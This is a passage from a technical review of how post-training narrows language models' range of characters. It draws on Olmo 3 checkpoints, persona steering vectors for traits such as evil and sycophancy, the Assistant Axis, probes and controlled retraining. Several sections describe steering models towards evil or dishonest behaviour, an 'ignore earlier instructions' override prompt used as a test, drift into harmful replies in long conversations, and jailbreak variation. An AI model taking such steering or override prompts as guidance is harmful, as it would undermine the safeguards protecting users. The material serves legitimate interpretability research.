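| Impoliteness | Base | 38.1 | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humour | each checkpoint | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
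| Humour | Base | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona, that post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed, and that most of the suppression happens at DPO. The DPO result is convincing for evil and humour, where steering with either kind of vector lost about half its effect at that stage. Evil vectors taken from 15 points in pretraining also all had less effect after DPO than before it. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Instruct branch also lost much of the variety in its default replies at DPO, so both kinds of measurement show a loss at the same stage.

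Sycophancy doesn't fit the pattern. Of the 15 sycophancy vectors from pretraining, 13 had a slightly larger effect after DPO than before it. The one in the table is one of the other two, so the table alone would suggest a decline that most of the vectors don't show.

For impoliteness, the two methods give different results after SFT. With vectors extracted from each checkpoint, SFT seemed to nearly eliminate the trait and DPO to bring much of it back, which would be odd, since Ai2 had no reason to reward rudeness. But the base model's vector could still push the SFT checkpoint 20 points towards rudeness. More likely, the SFT checkpoint wrote few properly rude replies when prompted, so the vector extracted from them was poor. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the team also used a different layer and a stronger push with the base model's vectors.

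### The rise at SFT

The measured effect of the evil vector roughly doubled after SFT, from 16.5 to 32.3. The researchers attribute this to the method, because a checkpoint that follows instructions plays evil Alex more consistently and so yields a cleaner vector. This cannot explain the whole rise, because the vector extracted from the base model also had more effect on the SFT checkpoint (24.0) than on the base model itself (16.5).

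The post-trained checkpoints also received their prompts in the chat format and a slightly stronger push for evil (0.55 instead of 0.5). The comparison between Base and SFT therefore has the same format problem as the dialect study, and it spans two rounds of SFT, Think's and Instruct's. The comparisons from SFT onwards are cleaner because the format and the push stayed the same.

The choice of vector reverses the overall result. With fresh vectors, the finished model is easier to push towards evil, sycophancy and humour than the base model was. With the base model's vectors, it is harder to push towards all four traits. Post-training may have rotated the trait directions slightly, which would weaken the old vectors even if the traits were just as easy to induce. The researchers compared the angles between vectors only within pretraining. Comparing the base model's vectors with those from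 SFT, DPO and the finished model would show how much of the decline comes from this rotation.

The steering effect also depends on the model's unsteered score. Suppose SFT raised a model's unsteered sycophancy score from 10 to 30, while its steered score stayed at 50. The steering effect would fall from 40 to 20, and the trait would look suppressed although the model had become more sycophantic by default. The unsteered scores therefore need to appear alongside the differences.

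Finally, the measurements are noisy. The sycophancy vector taken from each checkpoint raised that checkpoint's sycophancy score by 7 points at 210 billion tokens, by 42 at 415 billion and by 14 at 3 trillion. Nothing about pretraining suggests that a model's capacity for sycophancy would rise and fall this much. The reinforcement learning stage changed most effects by only a few points, which is too little to interpret. The fall in the evil effect at DPO is credible mainly because it recurs with so many vectors.

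### Apertus

Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, was a second test of early emergence. At its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), vectors for evil and impoliteness already raised scores by 11 and 23 points, respectively. The sycophancy vector became reliable a little later. The vectors from the end of pretraining also steered the finished chat model.

The researchers report less suppression in the finished Apertus model than in Olmo, except for the evil trait. This is hard to accept, because they pushed the finished model much harder than the base model. For impoliteness, they used a strength of 0.15 on the base model and 0.70 on the chat model, and the effect rose from 22 points to 29. For sycophancy, they raised the strength from 0.2 to 0.5. The stronger push could account for all of the apparent robustness. They also tested no checkpoints between the base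 and chat models, so Apertus provides no evidence about DPO.

The results for the last Apertus base checkpoint appear to include the same sycophancy measurement twice, with the same layer and strength. The effect is 11.6 points in one and 26.3 in the other, which gives another indication of how noisy these measurements are.

### Steering a trait and prompting a character

Even a perfectly measured persona vector would not show whether a user could still call up the character with a prompt. Steering inserts a pattern of activations at one layer, and the later layers turn it into text. A prompt has to lead the earlier layers to produce that pattern, and post-training may have changed whether a prompt can do this.

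Suppose DPO has taught a model to answer as the tutor even when the user asks for the joker. The later layers might be unchanged, so pushing the activations along the joker's direction would still produce jokes. A researcher with the weights would conclude that the joker had survived, but a user who could only type prompts would never see it. The model would have lost steerability by prompt but kept the representation.

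Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the descriptions of Alex alone generally produced the trait more often as pretraining went on, but the effect of steering did not follow this trend. Some checkpoints that seldom expressed a trait on request still gave vectors as strong as those from later checkpoints. Recording both measures, the rate of expression on request and the effect of steering, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning would directly test the claim that post-training only changes how strongly a model expresses traits.

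A trait is also only part of a character. A miser has opinions, habits and a way of talking about his neighbours, and a six-year-old has large gaps in what she knows. The team acknowledge that they analyse only single traits. Steered text can also be poor. When they steered the Olmo base model with the description-based evil vector, its continuations averaged only 56 out of 100 for coherence. Such text is good enough to show what a direction does, but not for extended role-play.

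### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors measure one trait at a time. Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction that measures how far a model is from its default assistant, whichever other character it is playing. They used finished versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five instructions, and a judge model kept the replies that were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over those replies to get a vector for each role.

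They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction with the most variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was near the evaluator end, about 3% of the range from the edge, but well away from the edges of the other directions.

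The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of averages, like a persona vector, with the default assistant on one side and all the roles on the other:

$$\mathbf{a}_l = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{assistant}}_l - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\mathbf{v}_{r,l}$$

Here $R$ is the set of roles that the model fully played, and $\mathbf{v}_{r,l}$ is the vector for role $r$. The researchers prefer this definition to the first principal component, which might measure something else in another model. The two directions were similar in these three models.

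Steering a finished model along the axis changed how readily it took on other characters. Without steering, a model told to be a lawyer would offer legal advice but still describe itself as a language model. Steering it slightly away from the assistant made it more likely to claim to be a lawyer. Steering it further away often produced an unprompted mystical, theatrical voice. Steering towards the assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour.

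Models also moved along the axis during ordinary conversations. Coding questions and practical tasks kept them near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away, and they sometimes gave harmful replies as a result. Holding the activations within their normal range on the axis reduced these replies without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers a model to one region of its persona space but holds it there only loosely. A model's default concentration can therefore be high on the first question and much lower by the twentieth, which single-prompt tests would miss.

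In base models, steering along the axis mainly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibited spiritual ones. The assistant therefore seems to build on a type of person the model had already learned in pretraining. The near-identical dimensions in Gemma's base and post-trained versions also support this, but they show only that the base model can tell the characters apart, because it was reading replies the post-trained model had written.

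Repeating this analysis on the Olmo 3 checkpoints could show when the default assistant moves to the edge of the range, and whether the role vectors draw closer together as it does. The base model has no default assistant, so the analysis would need a neutral prompt there instead, and the choice of prompt could affect the result.

### Honesty steering in the two Olmo 3 branches

*AntiPaSTO* compares one form of internal steering after every stage of both Olmo 3 7B branches. It trains a small adapter that adjusts the model's weights, so that one setting moves the model towards honesty and the opposite setting towards dishonesty. The adapter is trained on 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differ only in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest. It is then tested on 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The score rises when answers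 flip the intended way, and falls when they flip the wrong way or when answers to unrelated questions, such as the model's favourite colour, also change.

The author ran the same test with ordinary prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest:

| Branch | Method | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Adapter | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Instruct | Prompt | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
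| Think | Adapter | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Think | Prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The author suggests that safety training in the Instruct branch adds filters that block attempts to override the persona, while reasoning training leaves the internal structure more flexible. The adapter scores are too small to support this. Repeated runs with different random seeds typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, and the largest gap between adapter scores in the table is 6.1. That spread comes largely from models with much higher scores (Gemma 3 1B scored 31.2), and scores near zero may well vary less. But the Olmo scores have no reported spread, so a lucky run could explain the recovery in Think.

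The base model scored 0.0 with both methods, probably because the test requires an answer in a fixed form that a base model may not produce. The same model responded clearly to Moskvoretskii and colleagues' vectors in a test where it only had to continue text.

The prompt scores may be more informative. At Instruct-SFT, telling the model to be honest or dishonest flipped 15.2% of answers the intended way and 5.3% the wrong way. After DPO, those figures were 3.3% and 7.4%, so on this one trait the model apparently stopped following requests for a different character. Zhou and colleagues found that DPO made persona descriptions more influential, but they measured how far a description moved the odds of an answer. Both results could occur if the model's answers shift strongly but not in the direction the user intended.

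### When the activations and the replies disagree

A probe is a simple classifier used to detect information in a model's activations. If a probe can still detect something that the model's replies have stopped showing, the model may have kept an ability it no longer uses. Many people think this is what happens to the characters that post-training suppresses.

Probes can help measure narrowing only if their scores have room to change. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 short scenes that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Probes separated these scenes perfectly from neutral ones in both base and chat versions of Llama and Gemma models. Because the score was perfect before and after post-training, it doesn't show whether the models' range of characters narrowed. Recognising grief in a scene is also much easier than writing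 as a grieving person.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked OLMo 2 7B's answers, and a probe on its activations, through the stages of training. In their test, which does not involve personas, the prompt lists several people or things with a task for each, adds distracting text, and asks for one of the tasks. The base model got 194 of 400 questions wrong, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. The probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off. So the activations and the answers improved together, and there was no hidden ability for post-training to suppress.

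The model's answers and the probe results did diverge in an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model that Ai2 trained on code. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on lists of ten fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe showed no clear trend. This would be expected if the model still represented the right answer but used it less, but the evidence is fairly weak. With 300 questions at each step, the fall is about two standard errors if the questions were independent. In another comparison along the same run, the accuracy of a probe refitted at every step also fell, from 86% to 79%. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that a flat trend does not prove that the information persists.

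The probe fitted only to the base model lost about twice as much, so about half of its loss came from being out of date. The base model's persona vectors may have become less effective on later Olmo checkpoints for the same reason. A study that uses only vectors from earlier checkpoints will tend to overstate how much post-training removed.

Even if a probe clearly recovers information that is missing from a model's replies, that information may still be present in its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example. A model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it isn't. It always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct, but the right answer can always be worked out from B's score. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, an older open model, a classifier using the final activations did no better on the fully trained model's mistakes than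 one using only the model's output scores.

When a character no longer appears in samples, asking for it may still make its replies more probable without making them the most likely ones. Comparing the probability of a reply in that character's voice with and without the request would show whether this happens, and takes much less work than training a probe.

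## Retraining from the released checkpoints and data

Because the checkpoints and training data are public, a researcher can test which ingredient of a training stage caused a change by going back to the checkpoint before that stage, changing one ingredient, training again and comparing the results. Kou and colleagues did this when they added dialect pairs to OLMo 2's preference data. Sampling replies and reading activations can't identify the cause in this way, because they only describe checkpoints that already exist.

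### A controlled rerun, step by step

A researcher might suspect that the safety examples in Olmo 3's preference data, about 26,800 of the 259,922 pairs, cause part of the narrowing at the Instruct branch's DPO stage.

The researcher starts from the 7B Instruct-SFT checkpoint and first repeats the DPO stage with all the preference pairs, using Ai2's code and settings. The researcher then gives the retrained model and the released DPO checkpoint the same persona prompts. If the two models differ a lot, later findings apply to the researcher's version of the recipe and perhaps not to Ai2's.

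Next, the researcher makes two edited datasets. One leaves out all the safety pairs, and the other, the matched control, leaves out the same number of pairs chosen at random from the whole set. Both then hold about 233,000 pairs and need the same number of training steps. The control is needed because removing pairs shortens training, and a shorter run would probably leave more variety whichever pairs were missing.

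The researcher trains on each dataset from the same checkpoint with the same settings, using three random seeds per dataset, and compares the two groups of runs. The released DPO checkpoint is a poor control because Ai2 picked it from several candidates, partly on staff impressions.

Suppose the control runs lower the logarithm of the effective number of personas by 0.65 on average, and the runs without safety pairs lower it by 0.45. If results vary little within each group, the safety pairs account for 0.20 of the drop, or nearly a third. That share depends on the rest of the data. If the ordinary chat pairs train the model towards the same character, removing either set alone may change little, and the researcher would also need runs that leave out both.

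The amount of computing needed depends on the stage and the size of the model. DPO takes much less than Think's SFT. *PerMix-RLVR* could train its 8B models on eight graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each because it used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights to four bits and trains only a small set of added weights. Few groups could repeat the long reinforcement learning run behind Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

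### Training towards one side of a value

Much of the detailed retraining evidence comes from other developers' models, so it is better evidence about mechanisms than about Olmo 3's own history. Dierking and colleagues built their cultural-value experiment from 2,953 two-option questions on six cultural dimensions. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of training.

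For each dimension, they trained one copy of the model towards each end. This gives twelve runs per model and controls for changes that don't depend on the labels. If fine-tuning pushed every model towards planning ahead regardless of the labels, both copies would shift that way, and the average over the two would show no gain for the trained side.

A question counts as steerable only if the model gives the requested answer both when the prompt asks for one side and when it asks for the other. A model that ignores the request scores 0%, because it can satisfy only one of the two, and a model that picks at random scores about 25%. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 on unseen questions:

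| Llama 3.1 | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows requests for either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 updates, about 3% of the way through training. It ended at about 1% on the work and family questions too, so the drop was not limited to subjects in the training data.

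The 0.9% understates how responsive the model was. It still followed requests for the trained side, and it could often argue for the other side in its own words. A judge model rated free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side that training opposed, the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which still leans toward the requested side. A persona study depends mostly on free-form replies, so this smaller loss is the better guide.

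### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues call it a "can't" failure when a model doesn't recognise the answer that fits the requested side, and a "won't" failure when it recognises that answer but doesn't give it. Their recognition prompt differed from the steering prompt only in the task. When steering failed on a question, it was usually a "can't" failure.

The last column of the table shows how much the collapsed Llama models recovered after training only on recognition questions, for both sides. They also became easier to steer in free-form answers than the model was before any training, scoring 6.63 against 6.28.

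The recovery doesn't show that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it does. Before training, Llama followed both requests on 88% of questions but recognised both answers on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both requests without recognising both answers.

A second dataset suggests an even weaker link between recognition and steerability. The researchers took survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained Llama towards one group. Its recognition rose from 13% to 33% while its steerability fell from 46% to 31%, so losing the ability to recognise a view can't explain the fall in steerability.

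Recognition training may also work by teaching the model to use the description in the prompt again, since the two tasks have nearly the same wording, as the researchers acknowledge. A matched control would train the collapsed models for the same number of updates on recognition questions about a different dimension. If steerability recovered as much, the models had probably stopped using the description but retained information about the value.

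The repair also had side effects. In one of the twelve runs, the model's default fell back to the trained side on only 35% of questions. In another run, only 21% of the free-form answers were valid.

### One-sided labels and real preference data

Real post-training data rarely favour one side of a question in every example. Dierking and colleagues' RLHF runs come closer to real data because they included annotators who disagreed. The researchers trained reward models on preferences that favoured one side 100%, 75% or 55% of the time, then trained Llama against each one. At β = 1,000, the strongest setting, the model chose the majority side by default on 92%, 93% and 70% of questions respectively.

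The reward model had learned to score the majority answer higher on nearly every question, so the minority's preferences barely influenced the language model, and a three-to-one majority had the same effect as a unanimous one. If three-quarters of raters prefer a patient tutor to a joker, the result may be much the same as if all of them did.

The narrowing on each question may have been just as strong in the 55% case, even though it looks weaker. By a rough average of the published figures, those reward models preferred the majority side on about two-thirds of unseen questions, close to the language model's 70%. The language model probably adopted whichever answer earned slightly more reward on each question, and sometimes that was the minority's. Its answers would then have varied from question to question, but not when the same question was repeated.

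β did not work as a simple dial for narrowing. In multiple choice, larger values made the models lose steerability faster, but in free-form answers the order was roughly reversed. At β = 1,000 the final steerability score was 5.38, and at β = 10 it was 4.31. The β = 10 models also gave only 13% of their probability to the two answer letters in multiple choice, so the training had disturbed them in ways unrelated to the value. Anyone who varies β in a rerun should check that the replies are still coherent before interpreting a change in personas.

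### Setting the mix of characters directly

The same team also changed the training objective. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. If $p$ is the share of each perspective $s$ under ordinary RLHF and $q$ is the target share, the best possible share becomes

$$p^\star(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

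where η sets how cheaply the model can depart from the target. In the tutor and joker example, β = 10 left the joker with 0.003% of replies. With a target of 60% tutor and 40% joker and η = 3, the joker keeps about 6%. As β grows without limit, the joker's share approaches about 3% instead of zero. The penalty changes only how often each character appears and leaves the mix of replies within each character as RLHF would have it.

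A judge model rates sampled replies, and training compares the pooled ratings with the target. In two preliminary tests, the models moved towards the rewarded side of one value but stayed closer to the target on another. Because the ratings are pooled, a model could meet a 60/40 target for tutor and joker by always playing the tutor on some prompts and always playing the joker on others.

### Rewards that check only the answer

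In the tutor and joker example, rewarding correct answers made the less accurate joker rarer. *PerMix-RLVR* presents a general theory of this effect and an experiment on it. The experiment uses a persona stability score, which compares a model's accuracy $a_p$ across persona prompts $p$:

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p}$$

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 28.6% of a set of competition maths problems with the worst of 16 personas and 46.0% with the best. Its score is the ratio of the two, 0.62. A model that ignores the persona scores about 1, so a higher score means the persona matters less. A high score is good for a user who wants reliable maths but bad for one who wants a convincing weak student.

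The theory treats each reply as having a style $s$ and a chain of reasoning. If $\mu(s,x)$ is the probability that style $s$ leads to a correct answer on problem $x$, training changes the share of that style to

$$\pi^\star(s\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)\,\big[1 + (e^{\beta}-1)\,\mu(s,x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and a larger β means more pressure, as in the reweighting formula (the paper's own β is the inverse). The joker's share could fall no lower than 25%. If he were replaced by a six-year-old who is right 1% of the time, her share would fall from 40% towards 1.3%. Answer-based rewards should therefore strongly suppress characters who know much less than the model, but have little effect on those who are merely rude.

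The formula applies only to problems with a checkable answer, so it can't explain why a model would lose a character when the user asks for a bedtime story. Any loss there has to come from the effect of maths training on other prompts, which only an experiment can measure.

The team trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on grade-school maths problems. In the persona-mixed versions, each training prompt began with a randomly drawn persona, and the reward still depended only on the answer. None of the training personas appeared in the tests. The role-play column shows the score on PersonaGym's persona consistency task, which tests whether a model keeps to its assigned identity. The next column averages that task with four others, including one on speech habits.

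| Training | Role-play | Mean of five tasks | Competition maths | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.19 | 2.76 | 42.5% | 0.62 |
| SFT on standard solutions | 2.53 | 2.39 | 34.6% | 0.81 |
| Persona-mixed SFT, standard solutions | 2.88 | 2.50 | 34.2% | 0.88 |
| Persona-mixed SFT, solutions rewritten in character | 3.31 | 2.77 | 37.4% | 0.59 |
| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.79 | 46.8% | 0.68 |
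| Persona-mixed RLVR | 3.41 | 2.87 | 47.1% | 0.82 |

SFT on standard solutions reduced the model's role-play five times as much as RLVR did. It also lowered accuracy on the kind of problems the model trained on, from 83.5% to 75.8%, so the standard solutions were probably worse than the model's own and damaged it more generally. SFT on solutions written in character raised role-play above the starting level, so the choice of example replies mattered more than the choice of SFT as a method.

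The evidence that RLVR harms role-play is weak. RLVR lowered the consistency score by 0.13 and slightly raised the average of the five tasks. All the role-play scores match multiples of 1/32, as they would if two judge models each gave 16 characters one whole-number score. If so, the RLVR loss is four points in total across 32 ratings. The gain from persona-mixed RLVR over ordinary RLVR would be eleven points, which is more convincing but still comes from one training run of each.

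The stability scores also need careful interpretation. SFT on standard solutions raised stability to 0.81, mostly because the model's score with its best persona fell from 46.0% to 37.2%. The same starting model had a stability of 0.62 here and 0.71 in the team's separate survey of released models. That difference is larger than RLVR's improvement over the starting model.

Finally, Meta had already trained the starting model as an assistant, so the experiment measures how further training changed a range of characters that had probably been narrowed. Repeating the experiment from Olmo 3 Base and from Instruct-SFT could show whether RLVR narrows the range more when the range starts out wider.

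### Changing the order of the stages

Ai2's releases contain only one main order of post-training stages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared five orders, starting from three base models, including OLMo 2 7B. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the rest gave the second group's answer.

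The five training orders were SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt and strengthens the better ones. Here it rewarded opinions, unlike RLVR on maths. Combining eleven mixtures, five orders, three models and three ways of dividing the population gave 495 finished models. In the main comparison, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so any difference between mixtures came from the last stage.

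The agreement score is the share of answers that match the first group, among those that match either group. If 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model gives that answer 85% of the time, the model has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All five orders amplified the imbalance on questions whose content the training data covered. On other questions, the models moved towards the majority view, but usually by less than the mixture itself. SFT alone and the orders ending in DPO amplified the most, and SFT, DPO, GRPO amplified the least. Swapping the last two stages changed the result, so measuring each method's effect once and adding them up would give the wrong prediction.

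Liu and colleagues suggest a reason. GRPO learns from differences between sampled replies, but DPO makes a model so confident in one answer that nearly all the samples can agree, which leaves GRPO little to compare. This would also affect a search for lost characters in Olmo 3. If the joker never appears among the sampled replies, reinforcement learning can't reward him, even if the reward favours him.

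When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, most of the amplification disappeared and their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the data. This doesn't mean that reasoning models keep more characters. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think branch of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety at SFT, and answering survey questions in the right proportions is much simpler than voicing different people.

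### Undoing an earlier stage

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a political lean at the first stage and tried to remove it later. A second round of SFT with a mixture between 40% and 60% restored equal agreement from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the lean almost unchanged, and removing an extreme lean required a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some starting points, training orders that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture. A researcher trying to bring back a lost character should probably try SFT before DPO, although in the dialect experiment on OLMo 2 1B, preference pairs worked and a round of SFT did not.

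Models with the same final preference could also respond differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues took models that ended with no political lean and told them to ignore earlier instructions and choose a particular group's answer. This flipped 58% of the answers open to change in two-stage models that had also been neutral after their first stage, but 5% in those that had first leaned Democratic and 7% in those that had first leaned Republican. Two checkpoints can therefore look equally balanced on neutral prompts but differ greatly in how easily a prompt changes their answers, which is a strong reason to test steerability separately.

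The lean also passed from one model to another through unrelated data. The researchers had politically or religiously one-sided Llama models, among others, answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task datasets, one of them grade-school maths. Smaller models, including OLMo 2 1B, picked up some of the lean when trained on those answers. The teachers had unusually strong preferences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary teachers. But Olmo 3's SFT data is largely replies from a few other companies' models, and this experiment suggests that filtering out the obvious traces of those models may not remove their values.

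The experiment has no usable measurement of the models before SFT, because the base models had not learned the answer format and picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, regardless of its content. The results therefore compare post-training methods with one another and cannot be used to measure how far each method moved a model from its original opinions.

### How far a result from one lineage repeats

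Of these three groups of experiments, only Liu and colleagues' repeats the training with new random seeds. They ran all five orders with two more seeds, and the amplification remained. It also remained when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, and when they mixed general task data into the opinion data. The amount of amplification depended more on the order of stages than on the base model, so the broad pattern repeated across Llama, Qwen and OLMo.

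Dierking and colleagues trained each configuration once. Their twelve runs per model cover different values, which helps to show that the effect is general, but they don't measure how much the result would vary if a single run were repeated. The five runs per persona in *PerMix-RLVR* repeat only the test, so the spread across them doesn't indicate whether another training run would put RLVR above or below the starting model.

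Changing only the post-training seed may also understate how much results vary. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) found that which harmful prompts a model refuses varies far more between pretraining runs than between post-training seeds. If personas vary in the same way, many post-training reruns from Olmo 3 7B Base would agree closely with one another but poorly predict the results from another base model trained on the same data.

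Suppose, as an invented example, that a new pretraining run typically shifts the measured effect of DPO by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, and a new post-training seed shifts it by 0.03. Ten reruns from one base model would leave a standard error of about 0.15, because all ten share the same pretraining run. One rerun from each of three base models would reduce it to about 0.09, with less than a third of the post-training. This example favours applying the same change to several parent models, such as the SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, and training a matched control for each.

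## What can and cannot be learned from closed models through their finished versions

The strongest commercial models are available only as finished products. A researcher can sample their replies and measure how narrow the range of replies is, but many training histories could have produced the same result. The Olmo 3 branches are an example of how much those histories can differ.

### Two routes to the same score

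On the measure of variety that Karouzos and colleagues used, Olmo 3 7B Base averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

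The finished Think and Instruct models have nearly equal diversity scores but reached them differently. Almost all of Think's loss came at SFT, while a large part of Instruct's came at DPO. The difference is even greater because Instruct's SFT started from Think-SFT. Along that path, diversity fell by 62 points, rose by 24, and then fell by 23 and by 5. Someone who could query only the finished models could not detect that rise, and might assume that the two had been trained similarly.

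Other measures do distinguish the two finished models. On contested topics, Think's replies to the same prompt still contradict one another fairly often, while Instruct's mostly don't. This difference doesn't show which stage made Instruct's replies agree.

Knowing the names of the training methods wouldn't help much either, because all three branches ended with reinforcement learning and one of them kept 93% of its diversity.

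### One final share, many histories

The tutor and joker example shows what is missing. Let $g$ be the change in the log odds of the tutor against the joker during one stage. The changes add up:

$$\ln(\text{final odds}) = \ln(\text{base odds}) + g_{\text{SFT}} + g_{\text{DPO}} + g_{\text{RL}}$$

Sampling the finished model gives only the left-hand side, and the right-hand side has four unknowns. These three invented models all end up playing the tutor 97% of the time:

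| Tutor's share in the base model | Total change in log odds | Tutor's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 97% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 97% |

Training reversed the first model's character and barely changed the last one's. A researcher with access to the base models could distinguish these two cases, but couldn't determine how much of the total change came from SFT, DPO or RL. That requires the intermediate checkpoints. Even a known change during DPO has more than one explanation, because heavy training on a slight preference can have the same effect as light training on a strong one.

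Finished models follow a user's British spelling more than they follow African American English. In their dialect study, Kou and colleagues found nearly the same ranking in OLMo 2 7B Base, before any post-training, but an outsider who saw only the finished models could easily attribute it to post-training. The correlation between a variety's social prestige and how closely the model followed it was 0.78 before post-training and 0.85 after DPO. Post-training made the model follow every variety less closely but left their order mostly unchanged.

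They also tested five deployed chatbots, whose convergence ratios for British spelling ranged from 0.089 to 0.207. The Olmo base models in the earlier table scored between 0.129 and 0.196. Post-training may therefore have left the ratio of a chatbot at 0.207 unchanged, or it may have halved it from a much higher value, and we can't tell which from the chatbot's replies.

### Traits that come from outside the weights

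Researchers can run open checkpoints on their own machines with nothing added. A commercial model runs inside a larger system, whose effects on the output can be mistaken for character trained into the model.

A finished chatbot can include a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message. If a chatbot is always cheerful, its developer may have trained it to be cheerful or may have told it to be in the system prompt. Developers also sell the same model with different harnesses, meaning the software and instructions around it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes healthcare versions of GPT-6.2 Astra and other models, released in November, that pair the model with a harness designed for clinical questions. A persona study of the healthcare version would measure the model and the harness together.

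Filters can also hide what a closed model can do. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, classifiers around Claude Fable 5 block some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and refusal rates are materially higher than on earlier Claude models. If a researcher asks for a villain who boasts about his malware and gets a refusal, this may show nothing about whether the model can play villains. The API (the interface through which programs send requests to the model) marks such replies with a stop reason of "refusal", so researchers can count them separately.

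A reply may come from a different model than the one being studied. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 can move to an older model after a router switch, a retry or a classifier's refusal. If the older model is more willing to play characters, the study would overstate Fable 5.1's range.

The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT uses, and the company updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, kept the names, and advised developers to rerun their image evaluations. That fix probably didn't affect text-only persona tests, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change under a fixed name, and not every such change needs to appear in a changelog.

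Software between the researcher and the API can also alter the prompt. Since April 2026, the agent-building library Agno has added a user message when a conversation ends with the assistant's turn and the Claude model in use can't continue it (Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). This keeps applications running, but a researcher who wanted the model to continue a character's speech would be measuring its reply to a message they never wrote.

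Researchers can guard against much of this by calling a dated version directly, writing their own system prompt, logging the stop reason and which model responded, and sampling all conditions within the same few days. They can also repeat a small fixed set of prompts each day. If the scores change while the version name stays the same, something other than the prompts has changed.

### What a finished model can show

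The default persona is the easiest thing to measure in a closed model. Kumar and colleagues collected 1,280 Reddit posts asking for advice and compared the replies that Reddit users had favoured with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Depending on the model, 91.3% to 99.8% of replies were in the comforting "Healer" category, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of personas was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for the humans. Using a different judge model changed the size of the gap, but the models still showed a narrower range of personas than the humans.

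Sampling can also put an upper limit on a rare character's share. If the joker writes a share $p$ of replies, the chance of seeing none of his in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. If he doesn't appear in a thousand replies, his share is probably below 0.3%. If he writes one reply in 33,000, it would take about 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing him at least once.

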